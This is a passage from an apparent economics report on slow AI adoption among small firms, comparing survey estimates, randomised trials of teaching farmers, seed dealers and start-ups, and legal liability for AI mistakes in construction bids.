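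Farmers may also use AI mainly for paperwork. A small British firm in DSIT's combined group said it used ChatGPT in the office, but that the development of farming-specific tools was "pretty poor". In a case like this, the knowledge gap may lie with the software industry rather than the farmer.

### Why other surveys find far more users

In the half-yearly survey by two British trade bodies, the Federation of Master Builders and the Chartered Institute of Building, only 22 per cent of firms said they did not use AI at all. Designing Buildings' *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (2026) also reports that 57 per cent used it more than they had a year earlier. The 22 per cent figure implies that 78 per cent used some AI, six times the ONS rate for construction in the same half-year.

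Part of the gap comes from who replies, since builders who join a trade body and fill in its questionnaire are probably better organised and keener on new methods than the rest. This can't plausibly explain the whole gap. If 13 per cent of all builders used AI, users would have to be about 24 times as likely to reply as non-users to make up 78 per cent of respondents. Much of the difference must come from what counts as use. A builder whose accounting package suggests a category for each receipt might tell a trade body that he uses AI, but find nothing on the ONS list that seems to describe it.

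Firms that sell software to small businesses also publish high figures. Worsfold, an economist at the accounting software company Intuit, writes in *Britain's AI ambitions are growing, but are businesses keeping pace?* that about 70 per cent of British businesses use AI regularly, based on Intuit's own survey. By contrast, an SME Web article about the same country is headlined *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*.

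Matching a sample to the population does not solve this problem. Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* describes a typical online survey of 1,320 decision-makers, matched to the country's firms by region, size and sector. The sample has the right proportion of small builders, but those who answer online may be the ones comfortable with computers. The official surveys start from much larger and less selective lists, but they have a similar weakness because most firms do not reply. About 10 per cent of the firms in the Census Bureau's sample answered the extra questions on AI, and 26.7 per cent replied to the ONS.

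Senior executives also report high rates of AI use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms actively used AI. The ONS quotes their figures as about 78 per cent for American firms and 71 per cent for British ones.

Larger firms use AI more, so a sample with many of them will show more use, but size alone cannot explain a gap this wide. Even among firms with at least 250 staff, the official rate is 37 per cent in the United States and 49 per cent in Britain. The rest of the gap must come from what the surveys ask and who answers them. ONS suggests that executives report whether anyone in the firm uses any AI, while the lower estimates capture direct use by particular workers or business functions. In the ONS survey, large businesses were also much more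 likely than small ones to be unsure how much AI they used.

The two kinds of survey agree more closely on how much people use AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week, roughly 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

Surveys of workers also find more use of AI than surveys of firms. In Britain, 55 per cent of people in work told ONS that they used AI for work or education, while 35 per cent of firms reported using it. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first includes use for education and large firms employ many of the workers. The American survey covered both firms' and employees' use in the same businesses. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports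 that 17.9 per cent of American firms had used AI in the last two weeks and that 22.6 per cent had employees who had used it for work in the last six months. If the same ratio held in construction, the share of building firms where somebody uses AI would still be below 13 per cent.

Payment records don't rely on what firms say about their use of AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares survey figures with an index from Ramp, which provides payment cards and spending software to American businesses. In September 2026, 55.9 per cent of the firms in Ramp's data paid for an AI product or service. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses, but a firm that manages its spending with new software is probably more open to AI than the average roofing firm.

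Payment records also don't show how much a firm uses what it bought, and they miss anything free. In the DSIT survey, 27 per cent of the firms that used AI had spent nothing on it in 2024. According to ONS, wholesalers and retailers most often use free software, while construction firms are more likely to buy theirs. Payment data would therefore miss many shops that use AI, but fewer builders.

This evidence suggests that the official surveys miss some casual use by employees and some AI inside ordinary software, but it does not overturn their ranking of industries. The Census Bureau and ONS ask builders and software firms the same question, and software firms are more than four times as likely to say yes.

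### The reasons firms give

DSIT asked all 3,500 firms, including those already using AI, what prevented or had prevented them from adopting it. The most common answer was that they had not identified a use for it (71 per cent), followed by limited skills, expertise or knowledge (60 per cent). Firms then rated how significant each obstacle was. DSIT stressed that ethical concerns ranked highest, with 80 per cent of the firms that had them calling them significant, but few firms had them. Multiplying the share of firms that named an obstacle by the share of those that called it significant gives a better ranking.

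| Obstacle | Firms naming it | Share of those calling it significant | All firms with this as a significant obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills, expertise or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools for developing AI models | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Too complex to integrate | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
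| Cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

The third row is a reason for some caution about the others. In it, 49 per cent of the firms with no plans for AI named a lack of tools for developing models as an obstacle. Yet almost nobody needs to develop a model to use AI, and most of the firms that used text generation had bought it ready-made. Some respondents probably agreed with whatever the interviewer put to them, which would inflate the shares for skills and complexity as well.

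The Census Bureau asked for reasons only from firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months, about 56 per cent of the total. It did not ask the 22 per cent that did not know whether they would, although these may well be the firms that know least about AI. In the national figures that Garcia Luna describes, the most common reason was that AI did not apply to the business. Roughly 20 per cent had safety concerns, and a similar share lacked knowledge of what AI can do.

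In North Carolina, which closely tracks the national average in this survey, 63 per cent of firms with no plans to use AI said it was not applicable, according to the NC Department of Commerce. Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security came next at 22 per cent each, followed by the immaturity of the technology (13 per cent), its cost (7 per cent) and a shortage of skilled staff (6 per cent).

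| Survey | Who answered | No use, or not applicable | Lack of skills or knowledge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, 2025 | Firms with no plans to use AI | 81% | 59% | (23% of all firms) |
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26, North Carolina | Firms not planning to use AI | 63% | 22% for knowledge, 6% for skilled staff | 7% |

British firms were much more likely than American ones to say that they lacked skills or knowledge, and much of this gap is probably due to differences between the questionnaires. DSIT combined skills, expertise and knowledge in one answer, while the Census Bureau listed knowledge of AI and skilled staff separately. ONS found less of a shortage when it asked what had prevented or delayed adoption in the last three months. Lack of expertise was one of the most common obstacles, but only about 18 per cent of firms with 100 to 249 staff named it, and it was particularly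 common in that group. Cost held back 7 to 14 per cent of firms, depending on size, and 41 per cent of firms with ten or more staff reported no barrier at all.

In the British government's 2026 survey, 65 per cent of non-users said that AI lacked a clear business case or a proven return. Ingham reports that 67 per cent of users and 78 per cent of those planning to use AI named limited skills, expertise or understanding of use cases. The shares were 60 and 68 per cent in 2025, but the rise does not show that skills became scarcer, because the 2026 answer added understanding of use cases. A firm that could use a chatbot well but did not know what to use it for could agree with the new wording.

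In both the DSIT and North Carolina figures, firms cite cost far less often than having no use for AI, although ONS found that firms of every size consistently reported cost as an obstacle. The low ranking is believable for small firms because many tools are free. But owners asked about cost probably think of the subscription, and may not count the hours they would spend learning, which were the builder's largest cost in the threshold example. Some firms told DSIT's interviewers that their staff were too busy with daily work to look into AI.

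DSIT's list had no item for liability, so fear of blame is harder to find in these answers. A firm worried about paying for a program's mistake could only choose a related answer, such as unclear regulation, or "other", which 5 per cent chose. In the follow-up interviews, an architecture practice asked who would be liable if AI made a mistake in a design. Most of the firms interviewed said their doubts about trusting AI had not prevented or delayed its use, but firms that decided against AI for fear of a claim might describe the decision differently.

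### Does "no use for it" mean low returns or not knowing?

The most common reason firms give for not using AI is that they have no use for it. An owner who says this may have looked at what AI does and found too little to gain, or may not know which of the firm's tasks it could help with.

Firms that say they have no use for AI are hardly ever literally right. In 2025 the firms that used or planned to use AI did so mainly for marketing and administration, and every builder and shopkeeper does some of both. If a plasterer spends an hour a week on letters and quotations and a chatbot halves the time, he saves about 25 hours a year. He could tell an interviewer that he has no use for AI because he has reasonably decided to ignore a saving of that size, or because he has never heard that it was possible.

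Some of the firms DSIT interviewed clearly did not know what AI could do for them. A midsize retailer in the south-west of England found it "hard to really visualise" what AI would do in a shop. Someone at a large retailer in Wales, who claimed to know more about AI than anyone else in the business, said "we're just not aware of all the solutions that are available to us". The second case is surprising because a large retailer could afford to find out.

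Other firms gave reasons that training would not change. A small shop did not want to lose the personal side of its service. A very small firm in the group that includes farming had the money to barcode its stores, an older technology, but decided that the investment was not worth it. DSIT found that having no business case was slightly more common in construction and in the group that includes farming, where much of the work is manual.

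Among firms with no plans for AI, 81 per cent said they had found no use for it and 59 per cent said they had limited skills or knowledge, so at least 40 per cent must have given both answers. This means that about half or more of the firms that saw no use for AI also reported limited skills or knowledge, which left them poorly placed to judge whether it had a use. Some respondents may have agreed with every reason offered, but this is still the strongest evidence in the surveys that "no use" often reflects ignorance.

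The American answers suggest the opposite. Of the firms surveyed, 63 per cent said that AI did not apply to them and only 22 per cent reported a lack of knowledge, so at least about 65 per cent of the "not applicable" firms did not say that they knew too little. But firms can report only the gaps they are aware of. An owner who thinks AI is a tool for writing school essays will say that it does not apply to roofing, and will not report a lack of knowledge.

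Lack of skills is also a poor guide to which firms go on to use AI. In the DSIT survey, 60 per cent of users said that limited skills had held them back in the past, and 59 per cent of firms with no plans to use AI said that limited skills still did. The difference lay in whether firms had found a use for AI. The published totals imply that about three in ten users and planners named not having found one as an obstacle, against eight in ten of the other firms. This is partly true by definition, since a firm that uses AI has found a use for it, but it also suggests that firms often start once they see a use and learn the skills afterwards. If so, a course on writing better prompts may help them less than one that starts from a list of the jobs they do each week.

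Between the two British surveys, the share of firms saying that AI was not relevant to them fell from 51 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent a year later. The share using AI rose by 16 points over the same period, and most of that gain matches the fall. The work these firms do can hardly have changed much in a year, so for about a quarter of the firms that called AI irrelevant, the answer did not describe a permanent feature of their work. Either they learned of uses that already existed, or AI improved enough to become useful to them. The surveys do not show which explanation is right. The fall is also national, so it does not prove that builders changed their minds.

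Users' reported results support the owners who see little to gain from AI. In the 2025 survey, 77 per cent of users had seen no change in revenue, though 56 per cent thought their employees were more productive. In 2026, half reported higher productivity, which they called modest, and 64 per cent saw no immediate effect on costs. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge compared British firms that used AI with firms that did not, and found that the two groups had almost the same distribution of productivity. Yotzov and colleagues found more use among productive firms, but nearly all of the executives reported no effect on productivity so far, so AI is unlikely to be why those firms are more productive.

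These results probably overstate how much non-users would gain from AI, because the firms that adopted it first are likely to be those with the most to gain. They may also understate how much experienced users could gain. Of the British firms that used text generation in 2025, 60 per cent had started within the past year and another 15 per cent were still piloting it, so many were at the stage where the learning model predicts little gain or a loss.

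Low expected returns and ignorance can also cause each other. An owner who expects AI to save 25 hours a year has little reason to spend a weekend finding out whether the true figure is 100. This fits what a small builder in the north-west of England told DSIT, that the firm would rather AI was "an established technology" before using it. It also fits the finding that, among construction firms that used AI, planned to or were considering it, 23 per cent wanted to keep up with technology or industry trends, about twice the share across all industries. Builders who adopt AI for that reason have probably not worked out the return either.

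On balance, the surveys suggest that most non-users have not examined AI closely, which supports the idea that gaps in knowledge hold these industries back. They also suggest that many non-users would find only a modest gain if they did examine it, which limits how much teaching could achieve. The surveys would be more informative if they separated firms that tried AI and gave up, which have seen some results of their own, from firms that never tried it, as the HUD survey of house-builders did with heat pumps.

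## Experiments that taught firms, farmers and dealers

Surveys cannot show whether teaching would change the mind of an owner who says AI is no use to the firm. Randomised trials come closer, because researchers choose by lot who gets the teaching and compare those people with the rest. Few such trials involve AI. Most of the others took place on very small farms in India and East Africa, where the new technology was usually a seed. They are still the best evidence on whether missing knowledge holds people back, and on whether teaching users works better than teaching the people who sell to them.

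### Rice seed and the people who sell it

The strongest evidence on suppliers comes from Odisha, a state in eastern India. *Private Input Suppliers as Information Agents for Technology Adoption in Agriculture* (Dar, de Janvry and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of introducing a rice variety called Swarna-Sub1 there. The rice can survive up to two weeks of flooding and otherwise yields about as much as similar varieties, so it mainly benefits farmers whose land floods.

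The researchers randomly divided 72 blocks, administrative areas of about 136 villages each, into two equal groups. In 36 blocks, the government's extension service introduced the seed in its usual way. Local officers gave small bags to ten farmers, set up a larger demonstration on neighbouring plots and held a field day before the harvest. In the other 36, the researchers gave private dealers a pamphlet and the same 200 kilograms of seed per block, then left them alone. Most of the dealers planned to try the seed on their own land, and many planned to give some to good customers.

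About fifteen months later, 6.3 per cent of farmers in the extension blocks were growing the variety, compared with 9.8 per cent in the dealer blocks. The extra adopters were mostly farmers who stood to gain from it. Dar and colleagues used satellite images to count the days of flooding near each farmer's house over seven years. Informing dealers raised adoption by 6.4 percentage points in the half of the sample with at least three such days. In the other half the increase was 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between the halves is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so this pattern is less certain than the average gain.

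The trial compared dealers with an extension service that was weak even with the researchers' help. Only 5.7 per cent of farmers had been in contact with an extension worker in the previous year. Every group of blocks received at least one of the two methods, so the trial does not show how many farmers would have found the seed by themselves. About nine in ten farmers in the dealer blocks still did not grow it, many of them sensibly, because their land rarely floods.

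In the second year the researchers sent a text message to about 37,800 farmers, describing the seed and adding that local dealers might have it. The message did not measurably raise adoption, either by itself or in blocks where dealers had received seed. A single text can teach only a little, but it should have been enough if farmers had only needed to know that the seed existed.

Dealers both gave advice and stocked the seed. In the third season a stranger visited 280 dealers, said his father wanted to grow rice and asked what to consider. In the extension blocks, 51 per cent of dealers mentioned Swarna-Sub1, and the share was about 12 points higher in the dealer blocks. Dealers there were also less likely to recommend an older variety that cannot tolerate floods. But they were more likely to have the new seed in the shop that day, at 31 per cent against 19 per cent in the extension blocks.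 The gain in adoption therefore came from some mixture of better advice and better supply. Only the advice has an equivalent for AI, because a chatbot doesn't have to be kept in stock.

### What dealers need besides information

The Odisha dealers had a reason to recommend new seed varieties. The state fixes prices so that they earn the same on every variety, but only about 30 per cent of the rice land gets newly bought seed each year. By recommending a new variety, a dealer can make a sale to a farmer who would otherwise plant seed saved from the last harvest.

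To test whether this motive mattered, the researchers returned in the fourth year with a local charity that planned to demonstrate a new variety in a village. The charity asked each dealer to suggest the seed, the village and the farmers. A random half of the dealers learned that the charity would advertise their names at the event. The others learned that it would leave their names out and share the harvest among villagers as seed, which would reduce later sales. Dealers promised publicity spent 14 per cent longer choosing farmers and were 13 percentage points more likely to propose a village that was not on the charity's list, usually their own. About 9 per cent of these dealers chose a variety because it was already popular, compared with 16 per cent of the others. The sample was small and dealers were advising a charity, not a customer, so the test only suggests that profit shapes their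 advice.

A trial with sellers of maize seed came close to testing the earlier prediction that teaching dealers achieves little unless they can earn from it. Researchers trained randomly chosen dealers to store and handle seed properly. Separately, they set up customer ratings in randomly chosen areas so that farmers could see whose seed was good. The training alone had no clear effect on dealers or nearby farmers. The ratings brought dealers more customers and revenue, and farmers planted more improved seed and harvested more maize after two seasons.

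Training did help the dealers whose customers could also rate them. Ratings alone also improved dealers' knowledge of storage, presumably because they gave dealers a reason to learn. People in a supply chain can therefore lack knowledge because they have little incentive to acquire it, and in that case a course doesn't address the cause.

*Piloting the Distribution of Stress-tolerant Seeds to Agro-dealers* describes a 2025 pilot by PxD, a non-profit that runs advice services for farmers. PxD was looking for a cheaper version of the Odisha method and tested three ways of giving dealers free trial bags of groundnut seed in 12 blocks of the Indian state of Gujarat. When the seed company delivered bags to each dealer, all 16 dealers got one. When one dealer in each block held bags for three others whom PxD had recruited, nine of the 12 collected theirs. When PxD left that dealer to choose the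 other three, no other dealer received a bag, although two of the four dealers gave some to farmers. Few shopkeepers would hand a promising product to a competitor. PxD tried each method in only four blocks, and it tracked where the bags went but did not measure what farmers planted.

### Start-ups and the mapping problem

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports the trial that bears most directly on knowledge of uses. It studied what the paper calls the mapping problem, the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's own work. The trial covered 515 start-ups on a three-month programme at the business school INSEAD. Every firm received AI tools and credits worth about $25,000, and three hours of technical training a week. About half, chosen at random, also attended a weekly hour on how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The rest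 spent that hour on standard lessons in entrepreneurship, such as how to define a target customer.

Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* summarises some of the examples. One firm had automated all eight steps of getting invoices paid. Another built several prototypes at once, because AI had made each one cheap.

Founders who studied these examples found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the control group, roughly nine per firm instead of six. Most of the extra uses were in product development and strategy, while both groups used AI about equally for writing and research. The taught firms completed 12 per cent more tasks and were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times the control group's. They also wanted 39.5 per cent less outside capital, about $220,000 less per firm, but their demand for staff did not change.

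The count of uses is more reliable than the revenue figure. Only about a third of the firms had any revenue at the start, and the gains were largest in the top tenth, about 25 firms in the taught group, so a few contracts could change the revenue ratio a good deal. The results cover ten weeks and rely partly on the founders' own weekly reports, and the capital figure is the amount founders said they would seek. The blog post *The Mapping Problem* by thinkingaides points out that the researchers counted completed tasks but not mistakes. One start-up in the study used an AI agent as a clinical affairs specialist, a role in which misreading the regulations could be serious.

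The lessons also covered more than uses of AI. One example showed how a firm could put off raising money from investors, and the control group heard nothing similar, so some of the fall in demand for capital may come from that advice.

The teaching probably works better in start-ups than in building firms or shops. The start-up founders had applied to an AI programme, had few settled routines and could reorganise their firms quickly. A builder would also have to win over the other trades on each new job. The training that both groups received took about thirty hours, more than a chatbot would save the plasterer in the earlier example in a whole year. Because the trial tested what knowledge of uses adds for people who already have tools and skill, it does not show what the same examples would do for a roofer with neither.

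Some of the uses would still suit the building trades. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services start-up that rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collectors as a chain of AI programs. Another start-up, with no technical staff, automated compliance checks and bid pricing, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme. A three-person heating firm has all of this office work too, but the owner probably does it in the evenings, so automation would save him time without cutting the wage bill. It would add revenue only if he used that time to take on more jobs.

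### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Most shopkeepers who try AI do so without taking a course. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar situation with 640 small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. Half of the owners, chosen at random, could send questions over WhatsApp to an AI adviser built on GPT-4, which answered each with three to five suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide, which only one owner in the whole study mentioned when describing changes to the business.

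On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on an index of revenue and profit. The largest estimate was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, which rules out a large average gain but not a small one.

The average combines opposite results for strong and weak businesses. Owners whose businesses had performed above the median beforehand did about 15 per cent better with the adviser, and those below it did about 8 per cent worse. The evidence for the loss is firmer, because the confidence interval for the gain just includes zero. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version later published in a journal, reports a loss of nearly 10 per cent. Earlier experiments, in which researchers set a narrow task such as writing a press release, had found that AI helped the weakest workers most.

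Otis and colleagues searched 4,810 messages for the reason. Strong and weak owners sent similar numbers of questions on similar topics, and a program trained to identify an owner's group from the questions did no better than guessing. The advice they received was also similar, but they used it differently. Among weak owners, 39 per cent of those without the adviser reported discounts or advertising, and those with it were 12 percentage points more likely to do so. A discount loses money if it does not bring in enough extra customers. Strong owners reported changes specific to their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

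This looks like a gap in the ability to judge the adviser's output. The weak owners knew of a use for the adviser and could operate it, but chose poor suggestions from a mixed list. But the researchers examined the messages after seeing the main result, and other explanations remain possible. Weak owners may have recognised the better suggestions and lacked the money to follow them. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* notes that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes.

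The AI adviser may also have caused some of the failure. It had only the information owners typed in, whereas a good human consultant would ask what the shop next door charges before recommending a price cut. A newer model might ask such questions without prompting, and so might help weak owners who had received no training. The trial used one model throughout, so it cannot test this. The owners in the trial were also younger and better educated than most shopkeepers. The median owner was 26, had a degree and had been in business for a year.

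### Shopkeepers, seaweed and what people overlook

Two older trials in Indonesia, neither about AI, help explain why only some teaching works. For *Curating Local Knowledge* (2021), Patricio Dalton and colleagues surveyed small shopkeepers in Jakarta to find out which business practices went with higher profits. They then wrote a handbook explaining those practices, with help from successful local owners.

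Most owners who received only the handbook did not act on it, and it had little effect, much like the business guide in Kenya. Other owners, chosen at random, also received an invitation to a film about successful local shopkeepers, two half-hour visits from a facilitator, or both. These shops adopted more of the practices, and eighteen months later their profits were up to 35 per cent higher and their sales up to 16 per cent higher. Part of that gain may have come from customers who left neighbouring shops, but the visits took only an hour per owner.

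Farmers who grow seaweed by tying pieces to lines in the sea have to decide how large each piece should be. Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, found that experienced growers paid attention to many things but not to piece size, and most could not say what size they used. Trials on the growers' own plots showed that size affected yield and that their usual sizes were far from the best. Taking part in the trials did not change what the growers did, even though they could see the harvests. They changed only after the researchers gave them a summary showing the link between size and yield.

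Even long practice may not close the knowledge gap. In the target-input model, the user learns something about the right setting from each trial. But a grower who does not know that a setting matters learns nothing about it, however many harvests pass. Similarly, an estimator may use a chatbot for letters every week for years without trying it on a tender document. The mapping problem in the start-up trial is a similar difficulty in an office.

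### Advice to farmers, by phone and by AI

Phone advice can change what farmers do if it amounts to more than one message. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied a phone-based advice service that reaches millions of farmers in Odisha, the state where the single text message about flood-tolerant rice had failed. They randomly chose which of 13,675 rice farmers got access first. The farmers with early access knew more about the recommended practices, followed more of them, and reported modestly higher yields.

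Advice can also be cheap. J-PAL's *Video-based support for small-scale farmers around the world*, from a research network specialising in randomised trials, describes how the non-profit Digital Green used videos to help teach farmers. In one trial, the average farmer's extra profit was about 16 times the extra cost of the videos. Another team estimated that each adoption of a new practice cost about $3.50 with videos and $35 with traditional extension.

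Tailoring advice to a farmer's field does not always make it more useful, though. *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) compared tailored and general advice in 257 villages in India and Kenya. In half of the villages, farmers could send smartphone pictures of their crops to agronomists, who replied with advice on that field, usually within two days. In the other half, farmers received general advice for their crop. After three seasons, the two groups had similar yields, profits, incomes and knowledge of the topics covered.

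Farmers who received personal advice did not find it more relevant than the others found the general messages. In both groups, farmers who read more of their messages did better, but this is weaker evidence, since keen farmers probably both read more and farm better. The main result is a warning to anyone who builds AI advisers, because the agronomists gave the kind of personal advice such an adviser is supposed to give, and it made almost no difference.

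Users of AI farm advisers are enthusiastic. Digital Green now offers a chatbot called FarmerChat, and 60 Decibels' *Lean Data Insights For Digital Green* (2025) found that 68 per cent of surveyed users thought their way of farming had very much improved. But the survey had no comparison group, and more than half of those users had a university degree or higher, which is far from typical of smallholders. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports a survey of more than 800 users of several such advisers, and 30 per cent of those users had higher qualifications. The developers are now preparing evaluations of yields and incomes.

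Economists have begun proper trials. Abate et al. (2025) registered one of FarmerChat in Kenya, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*. A second, in Ethiopia, which the AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists as *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI*, compares training extension agents alone with training them and having them introduce the app to farmers. A third, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, is in northern Nigeria and is listed in the same registry. None of the registrations includes results.

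| Trial | Size | What the groups receive | Farmers without the adviser to compare with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, from late 2025 | 600 villages, 3,000 farmers | The adviser; a video meant to raise aspirations; both; neither | Yes |
| Ethiopia, from June 2026 | 317 villages, about 2,600 households | Training for extension agents; the same, with agents encouraged to introduce the app to farmers; neither | Yes |
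| Nigeria, from June 2026 | 240 maize-growing villages | Four treatments, with the adviser available to every farmer | No |

The Ethiopian design is the most useful for deciding whom to teach, because it separates the effect of an expert knowing the tool from the effect of a farmer having it. It may still miss a worthwhile effect, because the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only a rise in farm revenue of about 21 per cent or more, which few farm advice schemes have achieved. In Kenya the researchers added sessions in April 2026 in which users in 100 of the villages share their experiences, so the trial may also show whether farmers learn from each other's use of AI, as Ghanaian pineapple growers learned from each other about fertiliser.

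### Workshops for small firms in Britain and the Czech Republic

Ordinary small firms are also taking part in trials. Aristidou et al. (2025), in *AI Adoption*, registered a British trial for 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms, led from Stanford University and University College London. All the firms attend a half-day workshop. Some then get a year's free use of a paid AI tool, and some of those also get nine months of free consulting. Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes what seems to be the same project and says each firm leaves the workshop with a plan for using AI.

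The British trial almost reverses the design of the start-up trial. Every firm gets help with finding uses for AI, and the groups differ in whether they also get tools and support. Because every firm gets the workshop, the trial cannot measure the workshop's effect. The firms had also already expressed an interest in AI, so the trial excludes owners who think AI is irrelevant to their trade, such as plastering.

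The groups are also small. The plan was for about 200 firms to get the workshop alone and 50 to be in each of the other groups. If about half of the firms adopted an extra tool, a rough calculation suggests that adoption would have to differ by about 22 percentage points between groups of 200 and 50 for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Nine months of consulting might have that large an effect, but a free subscription probably would not, because many tools are already free.

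Researchers from the World Bank, Texas A&M University and elsewhere are testing AI Klub, a training course for small and medium-sized firms in the Czech Republic (*Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs*, AEA RCT Registry). The course runs over several sessions and tries to build links between the firms. If business contacts matter as much as they did in the spread of earlier technologies, these links could still help firms after the course ends.

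### Which knowledge made a difference

Teaching did least in these trials when it gave people information to apply alone. The text message in Odisha, the handbook in Jakarta and the business guide in Kenya all had little or no effect. Knowledge of uses did much more when teachers made it concrete, as with the start-ups' case studies and the seaweed growers' summary. The 44 per cent rise in uses is the best measure so far of its effect on AI use. No trial has yet taught people to judge AI output. The Kenyan result suggests that this skill may matter most for the weakest firms, because having an adviser without it left them worse off than having no adviser.

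A successful teaching programme can still leave most people's practice unchanged. If a programme for builders' suppliers raised AI use among British construction firms by 3.5 percentage points, the increase seen in Odisha, the share using AI would go from 13 to 16.5 per cent. If it raised use by the same proportion as in Odisha, a little over half, the share would reach about 20 per cent. Both figures are far below the 58 per cent in information and communication. Rice seed is a poor model for software, and a programme could do better or worse, but the dealer trials give no reason to think that informing suppliers would close the 45-point gap.

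These gains also do not show what the main obstacle is, because no trial compared teaching with better AI or with protection from blame. The start-ups all had the same models, and the Kenyan owners all used the same adviser. The trial of personal crop advice came closest to varying the quality of advice, and better advice hardly helped. No trial offered to pay for the technology's mistakes, so fear of liability could be as large an obstacle as ignorance without showing up in the results.

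One trial, though expensive, could test whether builders who turn down estimating software need training, a better program or a guarantee that the vendor pays for miscounts. Researchers could take 800 building firms and randomly assign half of them to a course on the software. Two more independent draws would decide which firms get the best available program rather than an older one, and which get the guarantee. Because every firm would count towards all three comparisons, the trial could detect a difference of about ten percentage points in adoption from each. Finding out whether the course works better alongside the guarantee would take about four times as many firms.

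## Liability: past product failures, law and insurance

Builders usually have to pay for a program's miscounts themselves, so a promise to cover them is worth something. The lawyers Bell and Ferri note in *AI Bidding Errors* that courts have seen few cases about AI, but the two expect contractors to answer for a program's mistakes just as they answer for an estimator's.

### Who answers for which mistake

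An architect, engineer or surveyor owes the client reasonable care, meaning the skill of an ordinary competent member of the profession. If an architect checks an AI-generated drawing as carefully as a competent colleague would and still misses an error, the client may have no claim. Builders usually promise more than reasonable care. In most American states, a firm that builds and sells a new house gives an implied warranty of sound work, and the buyer can claim under it without proving the builder was careless.

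A careful builder can still be liable when a design fails. The contractor MT Højgaard designed the foundations of the Robin Rigg offshore wind farm, between England and Scotland, to an international standard. One equation in that standard contained a value that was wrong by a factor of about ten, and the foundations soon failed. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held Højgaard liable for the repair costs of about €26 million, because it had also agreed to a design that would last 20 years. A builder who relies on a wrong AI calculation could end up in the same position.

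Product liability is a maker's duty to pay for harm from a defective product, and it can apply even if the maker was not careless. It generally covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself, but not a customer's lost profit, so it does not help a builder who loses money because a program undercounted the bricks.

American law forbids anyone to use a pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label, and whoever applies it is responsible even if an app recommended that use. Dealers apply about half of the pesticide they sell, so much of this risk falls on them rather than on growers. Shops are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. In 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible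 for its own actions.

| Mistake | Who answers to the injured party | Where that firm may recover the money |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate leaves out part of the job | The firm that quoted the price | The software maker, often for no more than the licence fee |
| A design specifies a beam that is too small | The designer, if careless, or the builder under its warranty | The firm's insurer, unless the policy excludes AI |
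| A spray recommendation damages a neighbour's crop | Whoever sprayed, often a dealer | The adviser or app maker, if careless and if the contract allows |
| A shop's chatbot promises a refund | The shop | The chatbot's supplier, if the contract allows |

### One miscount, from subcontractor to owner

In an invented example, a plasterboard subcontractor in the United States uses an AI program to measure the walls on a set of drawings. The program leaves out the top floor, so the subcontractor quotes $160,000 for work that should cost $200,000. The main contractor uses that price in its own bid and wins the job.

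The subcontractor will probably have to do the work for $160,000 and lose $40,000. JLC's *Correcting Construction Contracts* gives a similar example, in which a builder allows for 100 square feet of tile instead of 1,000 and has to accept the loss. If the subcontractor walks away, the contractor can often claim the extra cost of a replacement. The Supreme Court of California set this rule in 1958 in *Drennan v. Star Paving*, after a paving firm mistakenly quoted too little. If the next plasterer charges $205,000, the first one owes $45,000. English law is more favorable to subcontractors, who can normally withdraw a price until the contractor accepts it.

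Whoever supplies the plans is usually responsible for mistakes in them, so the subcontractor could blame the drawings, but not if the drawings were right and the program misread them. In a case that Justia summarises, a subcontractor finished the job, discovered that it had underbid, and claimed that the contractor had broken an implied warranty that the plans were adequate. The court rejected the claim.

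If the subcontractor goes bankrupt, the main contractor bears the loss, and its price to the owner is already fixed. The contractor may be able to withdraw its own bid, but a recent case shows how hard that can be. *Can owners hold contractors to their erroneous bids?* (Loulakis and Cullinan, 2026) describes how Olympus Painting Contractors bid about $5.6 million to repair a bridge in West Virginia. An employee had misread the owner's handwritten 9 as a 5 and entered $5,340 a foot instead of $9,340 for 177 feet of joints, which made the bid $708,000 too low. Olympus reported the mistake before the state chose a winner. The state awarded it the contract anyway and, when Olympus refused to sign, sued for the bid bond, a guarantee of about $280,000.

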